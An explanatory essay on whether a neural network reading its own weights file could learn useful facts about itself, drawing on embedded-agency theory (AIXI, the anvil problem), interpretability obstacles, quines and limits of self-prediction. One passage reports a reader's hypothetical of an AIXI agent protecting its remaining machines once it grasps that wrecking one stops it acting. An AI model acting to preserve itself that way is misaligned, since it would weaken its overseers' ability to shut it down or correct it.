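# Whether a neural network reading its own weights gains usable self-knowledge

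## What separates an agent from the world it models?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the network on many examples and shifting each weight slightly in whatever direction improves the output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of weights, stored in ordinary files that anyone with permission can copy, open or alter.

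A neural network could, in principle, read the file that stores its own weights. Finding out whether it would learn anything usable about itself requires both experiments on real networks and the theory of agency, where many standard models assume a clean line between an agent and the world it reasons about. A network that reads its own weights would seem to fall on both sides of that line, because it is both the agent and the thing it is reasoning about.

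### Weights, activations and the forward pass

An artificial neuron with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. With weights of 0.5 and −1, the inputs 3 and 2 give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. The inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. Researchers call these temporary results, which change with the inputs while the weights stay the same, activations or hidden states. A forward pass is one run from input to output, usually through many layers of neurons. The architecture is the plan for which neurons feed into which.

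Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to a language model. Each forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A network's weights help compute its output, but they are not part of its input. A neuron can multiply by 0.5 without representing the fact that its weight is 0.5, and an ordinary forward pass does not report that number to the rest of the network. To read its own weights, the network must receive them as input, as digits in its text or through a program it can call. The same number then helps produce the network's thinking, if it can be called that, and is also something the network can think about.

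### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the standard picture with the example of Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about the head itself. The line between Alexei and the game is a Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The only things that cross it are observations coming in and actions going out.

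AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as an ideal agent for any environment that a computer could simulate. In Demski and Garrabrant's notation, it picks its action at step *k* by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, *U* is a universal computer that runs it, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's prior probability. The last sum adds up the prior probabilities of all programs that, given the actions *a*, would output exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. The alternating maxima and sums to its left give the action with the highest expected total reward up to a final step *m*.

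The notation separates the agent from the world. Every candidate world *q* takes the actions as inputs from outside, and no *q* contains the maximisation that produces them. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures this as a wall with two slits, one for sensory data and one for motor signals.

AIXI also cannot include itself in its hypotheses, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this to environments that include a second AIXI. Such an environment falls outside the class that the first AIXI considers, so theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply. Using a computable variant, AIXItl, does not help much. AIXItl considers only programs up to length *l* that run for at most *t* steps per turn, but checking them all takes it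 more than *t* steps per turn. As Soares points out, it therefore gives zero probability to any world in which it exists.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, concluded from this that AIXI and AIXItl will sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", since neither can represent an outside event that changes how it computes, according to the Alignment Forum entry *Anvil Problem*.

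The claim about what AIXI can represent is firmer than the prediction about anvils. AIXI could learn a great deal about falling objects and about the robot body that carries its camera. But it has no hypothesis in which the blow alters the process that chooses its next action, because the formula keeps maximising at every step up to *m* whatever *q* does. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses the obvious repairs in a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and Rob B, who mostly speaks for Bensinger. Xia suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can at least expect its observations to stop. Rob B replies that a program that halts after the anvil is longer than some program that fits the same past and carries on, so an agent that has never died will give death very little probability. Programs that halt also represent only an end to observations, whereas an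 anvil might corrupt the computer's memory and leave it running.

Readers of the post disagreed. One of them, itaibn0, imagined AIXI running on several machines that share data. Such an agent could discover that wrecking one machine stops it from seeing or acting there, and might protect the others for that reason. Bensinger conceded in the comments that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI begins without a concept of death but eventually arrives at one.

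The formal proofs are recent and establish less than the informal claims about AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AIXI is a "Cartesian dualist" and examine a variant, joint AIXI, that uses a single distribution to predict its own actions, observations and rewards. They test it in almost the simplest possible environment, which gives the agent nothing to observe and pays a reward equal to its last action, 0 or 1. Joint AIXI still fails to learn this pattern on some sequences of actions, but an adversary has to choose those sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. After a standard rescaling of its probabilities, the same agent learns to predict every deterministic computable environment. Neither result shows AIXI destroying itself, but they suggest that including an agent's actions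 in its world-model can help or fail for technical reasons.

One exchange in Bensinger's dialogue closely resembles the case of a network with its own weight file. Xia proposes giving AIXItl a scanner that sweeps over its transistors and prints a 0 or a 1 to its input tape for each. She expects an agent with that much information about its hardware to form a realistic view of itself. Rob B replies that the agent could predict the scanner's output perfectly and would still calculate as if its future actions must follow from its present memories, preserved intact. AIXItl receives the readings like any other observation, so it treats the hardware they describe as part of the outside world.

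Rob B's objection is that an agent could understand every transistor it is made of and still fail, because none of its hypotheses can represent the fact that those transistors are doing the understanding. The objection therefore applies even if the readings are easy to interpret.

### Embedded agents and bridge hypotheses

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. A complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of her, which would be as large as she is and so could not fit inside her head.

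Soares uses a game to show why the channels matter. A box holds ten prizes and allows each agent one. An agent can crack the box and take all ten, but only by a very long calculation, and a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's thinking therefore affects the world without going through an output channel. Hutter's framework cannot express this game, because an agent there affects its environment only by acting. Any real computer faces some version of this problem, since computation uses power and takes time.

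Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent like Emmy should form beliefs about a world that contains its own reasoning. Soares breaks it into questions that no one had answered in 2015. One is which possible worlds the agent should consider, given that most programs do not contain it, and what it means for a program to contain an agent. Another is how to score the agent's predictions when the world can change the agent making them. A third is what should replace AIXI's preference for short programs when each candidate is a whole world that includes the agent.

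Part of the difficulty is that an agent's evidence comes in its own internal format, while its theory of the world is about something else, such as atoms or voltages. AIXI connects the two with a fixed rule that its observations are the output of the environment program. Bensinger calls this rule a bridge axiom and wants to replace it with bridge hypotheses, which are beliefs the agent can revise about how its experiences or computations correspond to physical things. An agent with a good bridge hypothesis can reason from "this chip will melt" to "I will stop seeing". Xia objects that an appeal to be more naturalistic is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm", and Rob B grants that the idea is still informal. Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant were unsure whether bridge hypotheses were even the right structure, and remarked that nobody imagines babies learning this way.

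Other approaches have made some progress. Wyeth and Hutter think well of reflective AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as itself. It relies on a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that consult the same device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter consider the agent's need for unlimited computing power a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement.

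A network reading a weight file needs a separate bridge hypothesis, that the file describes the network doing the reading. Even if it could work out exactly what the weights compute, it would still need to know that they are its own and not those of last month's version or of a sibling with different training. Without that knowledge, it could conclude "this network refuses certain requests" but not "I refuse certain requests."

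### The argument about access

People learn, plan and keep clear of anvils without ever reading their neurons, so a mind evidently does not need its own wiring diagram in order to act. An AI system is in the odd position that someone might hand it one. The sceptical view is that this would change very little. Neither the dialogue about AIXI nor the work on embedded agency states the argument for that view in premises, so the following is a reconstruction:

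1. Access to its own weights gives a network a list of numbers.
2. A list of numbers tells a reader what the network does only if the reader has some method of interpreting it.
3. Access does not supply such a method.
4. The boundary between agent and world moves only if the agent learns how its own computation works, or what could change it.
5. So access alone leaves the boundary where it was.

Rob B reaches the same conclusion about the scanner, but for different reasons. His argument rests on the equation that defines AIXI, so it would hold even for an agent that understood the numbers completely. No such equation limits what a language model can represent. A language model can produce sentences about its own deletion because it trained on plenty of text about computers and their failures. If reading its weights gives a language model no usable self-knowledge, there must be another cause.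 In the reconstructed argument, the cause is that the numbers are hard to read.

That makes the second and third premises matters of fact. A network might have learned during training how to interpret its weights. The third premise would still be true, but the conclusion would lose most of its interest because no actual network would have access "alone". The first premise may also be too modest. A system that finds its weights on a disk learns that they are in a file, where the file is, and that somebody could overwrite it. It can know this without interpreting any of the numbers, and AIXI cannot have this kind of knowledge about itself. A defender of the argument can answer that a sentence in the system's instructions could have provided the same information, so the numbers added nothing.

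### Ways of knowing and ways of checking

"A network that knows its own weights" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The simplest is raw weight reading, where the network receives the numbers and draws conclusions from them without using tools or running anything. In tool-assisted inspection, the network works more like a human engineer. It writes code, loads the file, runs test inputs through a copy, records the activations and perhaps changes a few weights to see what happens. Success may then come as much from the tools and test runs as from the weights.

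A network might also know something about itself without reading its weights. When a model is asked what it would do in some situation, its answer, called a self-prediction, comes from the same weights that would produce the behaviour. If the self-prediction is more accurate than any prediction an outside observer could make from the same public evidence, the model has what philosophers call privileged access to itself.

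A network's belief about itself can be true but useless, however the network acquired it. "My file contains seven billion numbers" might be correct, for example. A more promising case is a loan-screening model's output stating that it rejects applicants who mention a gap in employment. An experimenter can first test whether this claim is accurate by running pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. The claim should also hold for new cases, with occupations and phrasings unlike those that gave rise to it, because otherwise the model may have memorised a few results.

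The next test is harder to pass and easy to forget. The claim should improve on what an outsider could learn by watching the model's behaviour. If an outsider who has seen a thousand past decisions can predict the next one equally well, then reading the weights, or being the model, has added nothing to the record of those decisions.

The last requirement is value for action. Knowing about the employment gap should help the model act better, for example by passing those applications to a human reviewer or lowering its stated confidence in them. AIXItl with its scanner fails this requirement because its readings of its own transistors, though accurate at every sweep, give it no reason to move out from under the anvil.

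## Why might a network learn little from a list of its own weights?

Unlike AIXItl, a language model can represent facts about itself, but it may lack a way to get from its billions of weights to a sentence such as "I refuse certain requests". Several unrelated problems make this difficult, and solving one would leave the others.

### Size

Numbers use up tokens quickly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, measured how quickly with the token counter for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from the company Anthropic. The test material was a small game-playing network with 13,586 weights, printed in four formats:

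| Format | Tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three decimals, such as −0.137 | 62,900 | 4.63 |
| Two decimals, such as −0.14 | 62,600 | 4.61 |
| Whole thousandths, such as −137 | 35,800 | 2.63 |
| Whole hundredths, such as −14 | 35,500 | 2.61 |

Giving up a decimal place saves almost nothing. Dropping the decimal point and the zero in front of it saves about 43%.

Qwen 3.8 27B, which the programmer Willison (2026) runs on his laptop, has 27 billion weights. Listing them would take about 70 billion tokens (27 billion × 2.61) in the format that uses the fewest tokens and 125 billion in the one that uses the most. Models split text into tokens differently, so the true figures for Qwen would differ somewhat, but not by enough to matter.

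A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. The largest window that any company claimed in 2026 appears to be the 12 million tokens in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ*, though the company's *SubQ-1.1-Small Model Card* reports training on at most two million tokens and only exploratory tests at 12 million. Qwen's list would fill even a 12-million-token window almost 5,900 times. In 2024, the company Magic claimed a 100-million-token window (quoted in Willison, 2024), which the list would fill about 700 times.

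The network could read the list in instalments and take notes. At Gemini 4 Neon's price of $3 per million input tokens, one pass would cost about $211,000, which a large company could afford. The harder problem is deciding what to write down. Willison cites two findings from Sam Rose's essay on quantization, the practice of storing weights with fewer digits. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 leaves a model perhaps 90% as good as before, so most of the digits hardly matter. But removing one "super weight" can reduce a model's output to gibberish. A network skimming its own weights would therefore be right to ignore nearly all of them, but would have no obvious way to tell which ones matter.

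The token count is an obstacle only for a network that has to receive its weights as text. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen's file takes up 54 gigabytes, which an ordinary program can go through in minutes. When Willison tried it, the same Qwen model successfully interpreted the weights of a much smaller network, so a language model can make sense of at least some lists of weights. But Qwen's own list is about two million times as long as that of Kundu's game-player.

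### Symmetry

A network small enough to fit in a few lines shows the next problem. The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units, which are neurons between the input and the output, are enough to compute it:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

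ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", replaces a negative total with zero. The −1 in the second unit is a bias, a constant learned during training, along with the weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can swap the two units so that the one with the bias comes first. We can then multiply that unit's input weights and bias by 3 and divide its output weight by 3.

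| | Original | Swapped and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| First unit (two input weights, bias) | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3, −3 |
| Second unit (two input weights, bias) | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Output weights | 1, −2 | −2/3, 1 |

The network computes the same function even though six of the eight numbers are different. For the inputs 1 and 1, the rescaled unit gives ReLU(3 + 3 − 3) = 3, which contributes 3 × (−2/3) = −2 to the output. The other unit contributes 2, so the total is 0, as before. The outputs match for every input because ReLU(3*z*) equals 3 × ReLU(*z*), and dividing the output weight by 3 cancels that factor of 3.

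*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. For unit *i* in layer ℓ, and any positive number α,

$$W^{(\ell)}[i,:] \leftarrow \alpha\, W^{(\ell)}[i,:], \qquad b^{(\ell)}[i] \leftarrow \alpha\, b^{(\ell)}[i], \qquad W^{(\ell+1)}[:,i] \leftarrow \alpha^{-1}\, W^{(\ell+1)}[:,i]$$

leaves the network's function unchanged. Here *W* stands for the weights, *b* for the biases, and the last step divides everything that leaves the unit by α. Since α can be any positive number, each ReLU network belongs to an infinite family of lists that all compute the same thing. Swapping adds more. A layer of *r* units has *r*! possible orders, a count that *Weight Space Representation* (2026) works out for adapters, the small sets of extra weights that people add to a model to change its behaviour. Kundu's game-player has two hidden layers of 64 units,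 and so about 10¹⁷⁸ orders. (It uses a smooth function, tanh, in place of ReLU. That rules out rescaling by 3, though one can still flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit.)

The largest weight by magnitude in the original XOR list is the −2 on the output side, but in the new list it is a 3 on the input side. A reader who looked for the largest weights would therefore focus on different parts of two networks that behave identically. A system that compared its weights with last month's, number by number, might wrongly conclude that someone had changed its behaviour.

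Some weight changes leave a network's outputs the same only because of the data. If the XOR network had a third input that always copied the first, weights of 1 and 0 on the two copies would have the same effect as weights of 6 and −5. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls this input-nullspace invariance, meaning that the input weights can change in any direction that the data never exercise. The list of weights does not show which directions those are. Other symmetries can depend on the particular weights. If a unit in a second layer receives only negative weights and a negative bias, it always outputs 0, because the ReLU units feeding it never go below zero. Its output weight could then be anything. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, some settings of the weights have no such hidden symmetries. It was still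 an open question in which cases swapping and rescaling are the only symmetries.

Still, symmetry is probably the least serious of the obstacles, because each list determines only one function, even though many lists can share that function. A reader can also remove much of the symmetry by normalising the weights, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does. In the XOR case, a reader can make the two lists identical by scaling each unit until its input weights have length 1, adjusting the output weight to compensate, and listing the units in order of bias.

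A reader can also learn to ignore the symmetry. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained one network to read the weights of image classifiers, each of which detected one of a thousand object categories, and name the category. At first, the right answer was among the reader's top ten guesses for 47% of the classifiers it had not seen before. Atkinson then added up to 400 copies of each original classifier to the training data, with the units shuffled, and the figure rose to 86.2%. The order of the units had caused many of the reader's earlier errors. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the field that treats trained weights as data, with symmetries that a well-designed reader can exploit.

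### Superposition

Even with the units in a standard order, a reader could not label each one with a single concept, such as wheels or fur, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input that the network keeps track of. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, A and B, whose outputs can be negative, and that it has to keep track of wheels, fur and windows. Two neurons give a flat plane to work in, and three directions fit evenly into a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

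| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Windows | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone who reads only neuron A and finds −0.5 cannot tell fur from windows. If A is 0, the picture may contain none of the features, all three together, or fur at full strength with wheels at half. The weights are ambiguous in the same way. A unit in the next layer that detects fur would put a weight of −0.5 on A and 0.87 on B, while a unit that detects windows would put −0.5 on A and −0.87 on B, so the weight on A alone cannot show which feature the unit detects.

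Reading both neurons together solves this as long as only one feature is present at a time. With only fur present, the fur detector gives (−0.5)² + (0.87)², which is about 1, and the other two give −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. With fur and wheels both present, the neurons are at 0.5 and 0.87, and the fur and wheel detectors each give only 0.5. With all three features present, the directions cancel and both neurons are at 0, so the features can't be recovered. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists two conditions for superposition to work: few features can be active on any one input, and the network must be able to tolerate some interference.

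According to the same book-length account, rare features are therefore the natural candidates for sharing neurons, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. An outsider with a record of a thousand past decisions can already describe what the network commonly does. Reading the weights would be most valuable for behaviour too rare to appear in that record, but the features behind such behaviour are the most likely to share neurons, which makes them harder to isolate.

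How closely real networks resemble the triangle is uncertain. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the main source for the idea, studied small artificial networks. It presents superposition and polysemantic neurons as likely to carry over to real networks, but treats the geometry as much less certain to do so. It cites some evidence from real networks. Polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image network, where features tend to be rarer, and neurons in the first layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. But superposition may explain only some of these neurons, since two features at right angles in a two-neuron layer would also produce mixed neurons if their directions ran diagonally.

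### Composition

In the XOR network, each unit has a simple function and nothing is in superposition, yet the individual weights still have no fixed meaning. For example, the weight from *x*₁ to *h*₂ is 1. If *x*₂ is 0, raising *x*₁ from 0 to 1 leaves *h*₂ at 0, so the weight has no effect. If *x*₂ is 1, the same change switches *h*₂ on and subtracts 2 from the output. The network computes *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ when the inputs add up to between 0 and 1, and *y* = 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ when they add up to more than 1. Raising *x*₁ therefore increases the output in the first range and decreases it in the second, even though the weights are the same.

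The effect also depends on later layers. Changing the last output weight from −2 to −1 gives *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, which is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 in the other three cases, so the network now computes ordinary "or". A reader who perfectly understood all six numbers in the hidden layer could not have told from those numbers alone which function the network computed.

The number of routes from a weight to an output grows quickly in larger networks. For the board game Go, Kundu used a network with 243 inputs, six hidden layers of 512 units and 82 outputs, which is tiny by the standards of language models. A weight in its first layer can influence any one output along 512⁵ routes, or about 35 trillion. If the layers only multiplied and added, the number of routes would not matter, because the layers could be combined into a single table of 243 by 82 numbers. ReLU prevents this because different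 inputs switch on different sets of units, and each set gives a different table.

The weights also don't specify what the inputs stand for. The XOR network would have the same eight numbers whether it controlled a lamp with two switches or flagged two records that disagree. Kundu ran into this problem when Claude correctly found the bytes of console memory that a Ms. Pac-Man player relied on, but never managed to name the game because it didn't remember what those bytes held. A language model reading its own weights has an advantage at the bottom layer, because its vocabulary file lists the token that each input represents. Higher up, the inputs are activations from the layer below, so the model also has to work out their meaning from the weights.

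### Illegible to whom?

Each of these obstacles depends on how the weights are read. Seventy billion tokens are too many for a context window but fit on a disk. Superposition misleads someone who examines one neuron at a time, and composition misleads someone who examines one layer at a time. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* uses this point to defend neural networks. It traces the complaint that their numbers are meaningless from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1988 to Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", and answers it with the example of a compressed photograph. A JPEG file looks like noise in a program that displays raw bytes, but nobody concludes that the picture is gone, because "the format assumes a viewer". Compiled software is just as unreadable byte by byte, and engineers who have lost the source code use decompilers to recover a readable version.

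The essay also argues that superposition is an overlay, like several exposures on one negative, and that an overlay can be sharpened but a lossy copy cannot. The triangle of features only partly supports this. Two neurons can hold all three features without loss if only one is present at a time, but when all three are present, the layer outputs zeros, just as it does for an empty picture.

The comparison with a photograph also makes weights seem easier to read than they are. Engineers wrote the JPEG standard before anyone saved a picture in it, so a viewer was guaranteed to exist, whereas nobody designed the encoding in which training stores what a network has learned. The network itself does decode its weights, but into behaviour rather than a description of behaviour. By the essay's own account, most successful reading so far has looked at activations more than at weights, which requires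 running the network.

Even so, the reply shows that the numbers are not illegible in themselves. A network may still learn little from its own weights, because it benefits from a capable reader only if it is that reader, becomes it through training, or can call on it. Atkinson's reader had 400 million weights and read about 400,000 at a time, a ratio of a thousand to one, and he notes that every earlier paper in the field had also used a medium-sized model to read a small or tiny one. A network reading itself has a ratio of one to one. Atkinson's reader was also narrow. When he gave it classifiers that recognised two categories instead of one, both categories appeared among its ten best guesses only 8.1% of the time, which is far better than chance but far short of understanding any network it is given.

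The illegibility argument would hold against every reader only if nobody could extract any usable fact from the weights by any method. As Atkinson says, weights and architecture together determine what a network does on every possible input, so the file lacks only facts about the outside world, such as what the inputs stand for. The argument would therefore have to rest on the difficulty of extracting the information, not on its absence. Some limits on extraction do apply to every reader, but they would have to cover every usable fact, even the crudest.

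A network can still learn some useful facts from its weights. Suppose that a loan-screening model has one input for a gap in employment, and that all the weights leading out of that input are zero. The model's output then cannot depend on that input, however many other weights there are and even if each neuron responds to several unrelated features. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units leaves the zeros in place. A reader who knows which input is which needs to check only one row of weights to establish this for every future applicant, whereas an outsider with a thousand past decisions could only estimate the input's effect. The zeros would not prove that the model treats people with gaps fairly, since another input, such as total years worked, might reveal the gap. But the model could use what it learned, for instance by not sending an application to a human reviewer merely because the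 gap box is ticked.

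## Could a network work out its own behaviour from its weights in principle?

It takes only a moment to check whether a row of weights is all zeros, but most questions about a network are much harder to answer. Some of the difficulty comes from slow hardware or poor methods and may disappear as these improve. Logic and the theory of computation also set limits that no improvement can remove, though these are narrower than they first appear.

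### Programs that describe themselves

It can seem that nothing could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would need to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, show that this is wrong. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a two-line example in the programming language Python:

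```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name *s*. The second line fills the template's blank, written %r, with a quoted copy of the template itself, and prints the result. The \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single %. The output is the same two lines. The program avoids an infinite regress by using the template twice, first as instructions for what to print and then as part of the printed text.

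Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. Let *Q* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some further input *y*. Then there is a program *p* that does whatever *Q* would do with *p*'s own text:

$$p(y) = Q(p, y) \quad \text{for every input } y$$

If *Q* prints the text it receives, *p* is a quine. If *Q* is a method for analysing programs, *p* applies that method to itself. A program can therefore, in principle, study its own complete source code, but the theorem guarantees only access to the code, and someone still has to devise a useful *Q*.

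Neural networks face an extra problem because they have far more weights than outputs. A last layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights, so the network cannot output even that layer's weights in one pass. Chang and Lipson got round this by giving their network the position of a weight and training it to output the number stored there. The network needed 20,100 passes to report all 20,100 of its weights.

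Ordinary training reduced the total squared error from 90.16 to 32.10. Chang and Lipson then alternated training with a step that replaced every weight with the network's own prediction of it. This reduced the error to 0.86, or about 0.0065 per weight. A network whose weights are all zero predicts its own weights perfectly, because it always outputs zero. The replacement step alone produced this "zero quine", but alternating it with training kept the weights at normal sizes.

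The self-description also left out about two million numbers, which connected the network's inputs, one for each weight, to its 100 first-layer units. Chang and Lipson fixed these numbers at random and did not require the network to output them. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes the related criticism that every output neuron needs at least one more weight, so the network has to encode its weights indirectly and hardly counts as truly self-replicating.

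Self-description also took up capacity. When Chang and Lipson trained a similar network both to report its weights and to classify handwritten digits, it classified 90.41% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network that only classified digits. With further training, it became better at classifying digits and worse at reporting its weights.

A network that reads its weights from a disk avoids most of these problems, because it does not need to store the weights a second time or output them all at once. It can look up parts of the file as it needs them, just as people consult dictionaries they could never memorise.

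### The cost of running a copy

A system with its weights file and a computer can answer some questions about itself exactly, without interpreting the weights. To find out how it would decide a particular loan application, it can load the weights into a second process and run it on the application. The copy needs the same input and software, and the same random numbers if the system uses any. Each answer requires a full run and doesn't explain the decision.

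A network cannot in general work out its own behaviour within a single forward pass. Suppose it has 40 layers, each using the output of the one before. To tell whether its decision on an application would differ from last year's, it has to work out the new decision and then compare the two. If the new decision needs all 40 layers, none are left for the comparison. The network could still answer if the decision is easy enough to be ready by layer 20, or if it makes the same decision about everyone.

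A language model can perform more steps of computation by writing down intermediate results, since each new token brings another forward pass. But a network that uses each of its 27 billion weights once per pass performs 27 billion multiplications. At one multiplication per token, it would need 27 billion passes to reproduce a single pass, whereas a program could do so by running a copy of the network once.

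### Doing the opposite

Running a copy fails in a more fundamental way when the agent's choice depends on the result. Suppose an agent has to output 0 or 1, and follows the rule "run a copy of yourself and output the number it doesn't".

1. The agent starts a copy and waits for its output.
2. The copy follows the same rule, so it starts a second copy and waits.
3. The second copy starts a third, and so on, so nobody ever receives an output to reverse.

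If the agent finished in *T* steps, those steps would include the copy's *T* steps and at least one more to reverse the result. *T* would then be at least *T* + 1, which is impossible.

A time limit ensures that the agent finishes, but the prediction is then wrong. Suppose that the third copy runs out of time and outputs 0 by default:

| | Prediction it receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third copy | none | 0 |
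| Second copy | 0 | 1 |
| First copy | 1 | 0 |
| Agent | 0 | 1 |

The first copy outputs 0 and the agent outputs 1. The copies are no longer exact because each has less time than the one that started it. A faster computer would add rows to the table, but the last prediction would still be wrong.

Replacing the simulation with a perfect reading of the weights would not help. If *P* is the prediction the agent receives and *A* is its action, the agent's rule is *A* = 1 − *P*. A correct prediction requires *P* = *A*, so *P* = 1 − *P*. The only solution is ½, which is not one of the options. A prediction of ½ can be correct if the agent can act at random, for example by outputting 1 with probability 1 − *P*. The reflective oracles that Wyeth and Hutter discuss avoid contradictions in a similar way.

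Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no machine could fully predict its own future, even in a universe where the past determines everything. One of his arguments was that a machine describing itself must also describe the act of describing, so its description can never catch up. This is a difficulty for a network reporting its current activations, which change as it reports them, but its weights stay the same while it reads them. Another argument used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Popper suggested that a machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this kind about itself. But a designer could make the machine respond to all such questions with an error message, and the machine could easily predict that response.

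MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, credits Popper with the basic logical point and applies it to someone choosing between porridge and prunes. An observer who knew everything about the chooser's brain could not give the chooser an infallible prediction, because reading it would change the brain it was based on. If the observer revised the prediction to allow for that change, reading the new version would change the brain again, and so on without end. If the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept the prediction secret could be right every time. MacKay contrasts this choice with a sneeze, which past a certain point happens whatever the person has read.

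The regress does not always prevent a correct prediction, however. With two options, there are four ways in which the chooser might react:

| Told "porridge", chooses | Told "prunes", chooses | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | Porridge |
| Prunes | Prunes | Prunes |
| Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Prunes | Porridge | None |

Only the contrary chooser in the last row makes a correct prediction impossible. MacKay would say that even a prediction that comes true loses its scientific validity once the chooser has seen it, because the chooser was free to defy it. That matters for moral responsibility, which is his subject, but a prediction that comes true is enough for a network that needs to know what it will do.

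Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that contrary choosers are easy to build. A short program can take in a prediction of its output and output the opposite. Anyone who has to reveal their prediction to the program will get it wrong, even with complete information, because the prediction helps cause the output. Ismael's shortest example is a machine that has to answer the question "Is the answer that is about to appear 'no'?" A language model that had to answer "yes" or "no" would be wrong either way, so reading its own weights could not help. Predictions that hardly affect their subject, such as Ismael's example of the tides in New Zealand, do not have this problem.

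Philosophers disagree about how much follows from such cases. Takács claims that an agent's prediction of itself is "objectively impossible". Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox shows only that one cannot predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Syrakos's view fits neural networks better. A program that always outputs 1, whatever anyone tells it, can easily predict itself, and so can any agent in the first three rows of the table about breakfast.

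A model may even predict its own behaviour in order to change it. Suppose the loan-screening model discovers that it tends to reject applicants with employment gaps, and stops doing so. The prediction "I will reject this applicant" is then false, but "I would have rejected this applicant if I hadn't known about my tendency" is still true, and is more useful to know. Running a copy of the model on the application alone can confirm it.

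### Claims about every input

Running a copy of the network shows what it does on one input, but a claim such as "I never approve a loan larger than the applicant's income" covers every input. For programs in general, Henry Rice proved in 1951 that any question about what a program computes is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

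A single forward pass always ends and works with a limited number of digits, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. In principle, someone could try every input, but there can be far too many to try. A form with 300 yes-or-no boxes, for example, can be filled in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. A language model that can write unlimited notes and run programs is closer to the kind of system that Rice's theorem covers.

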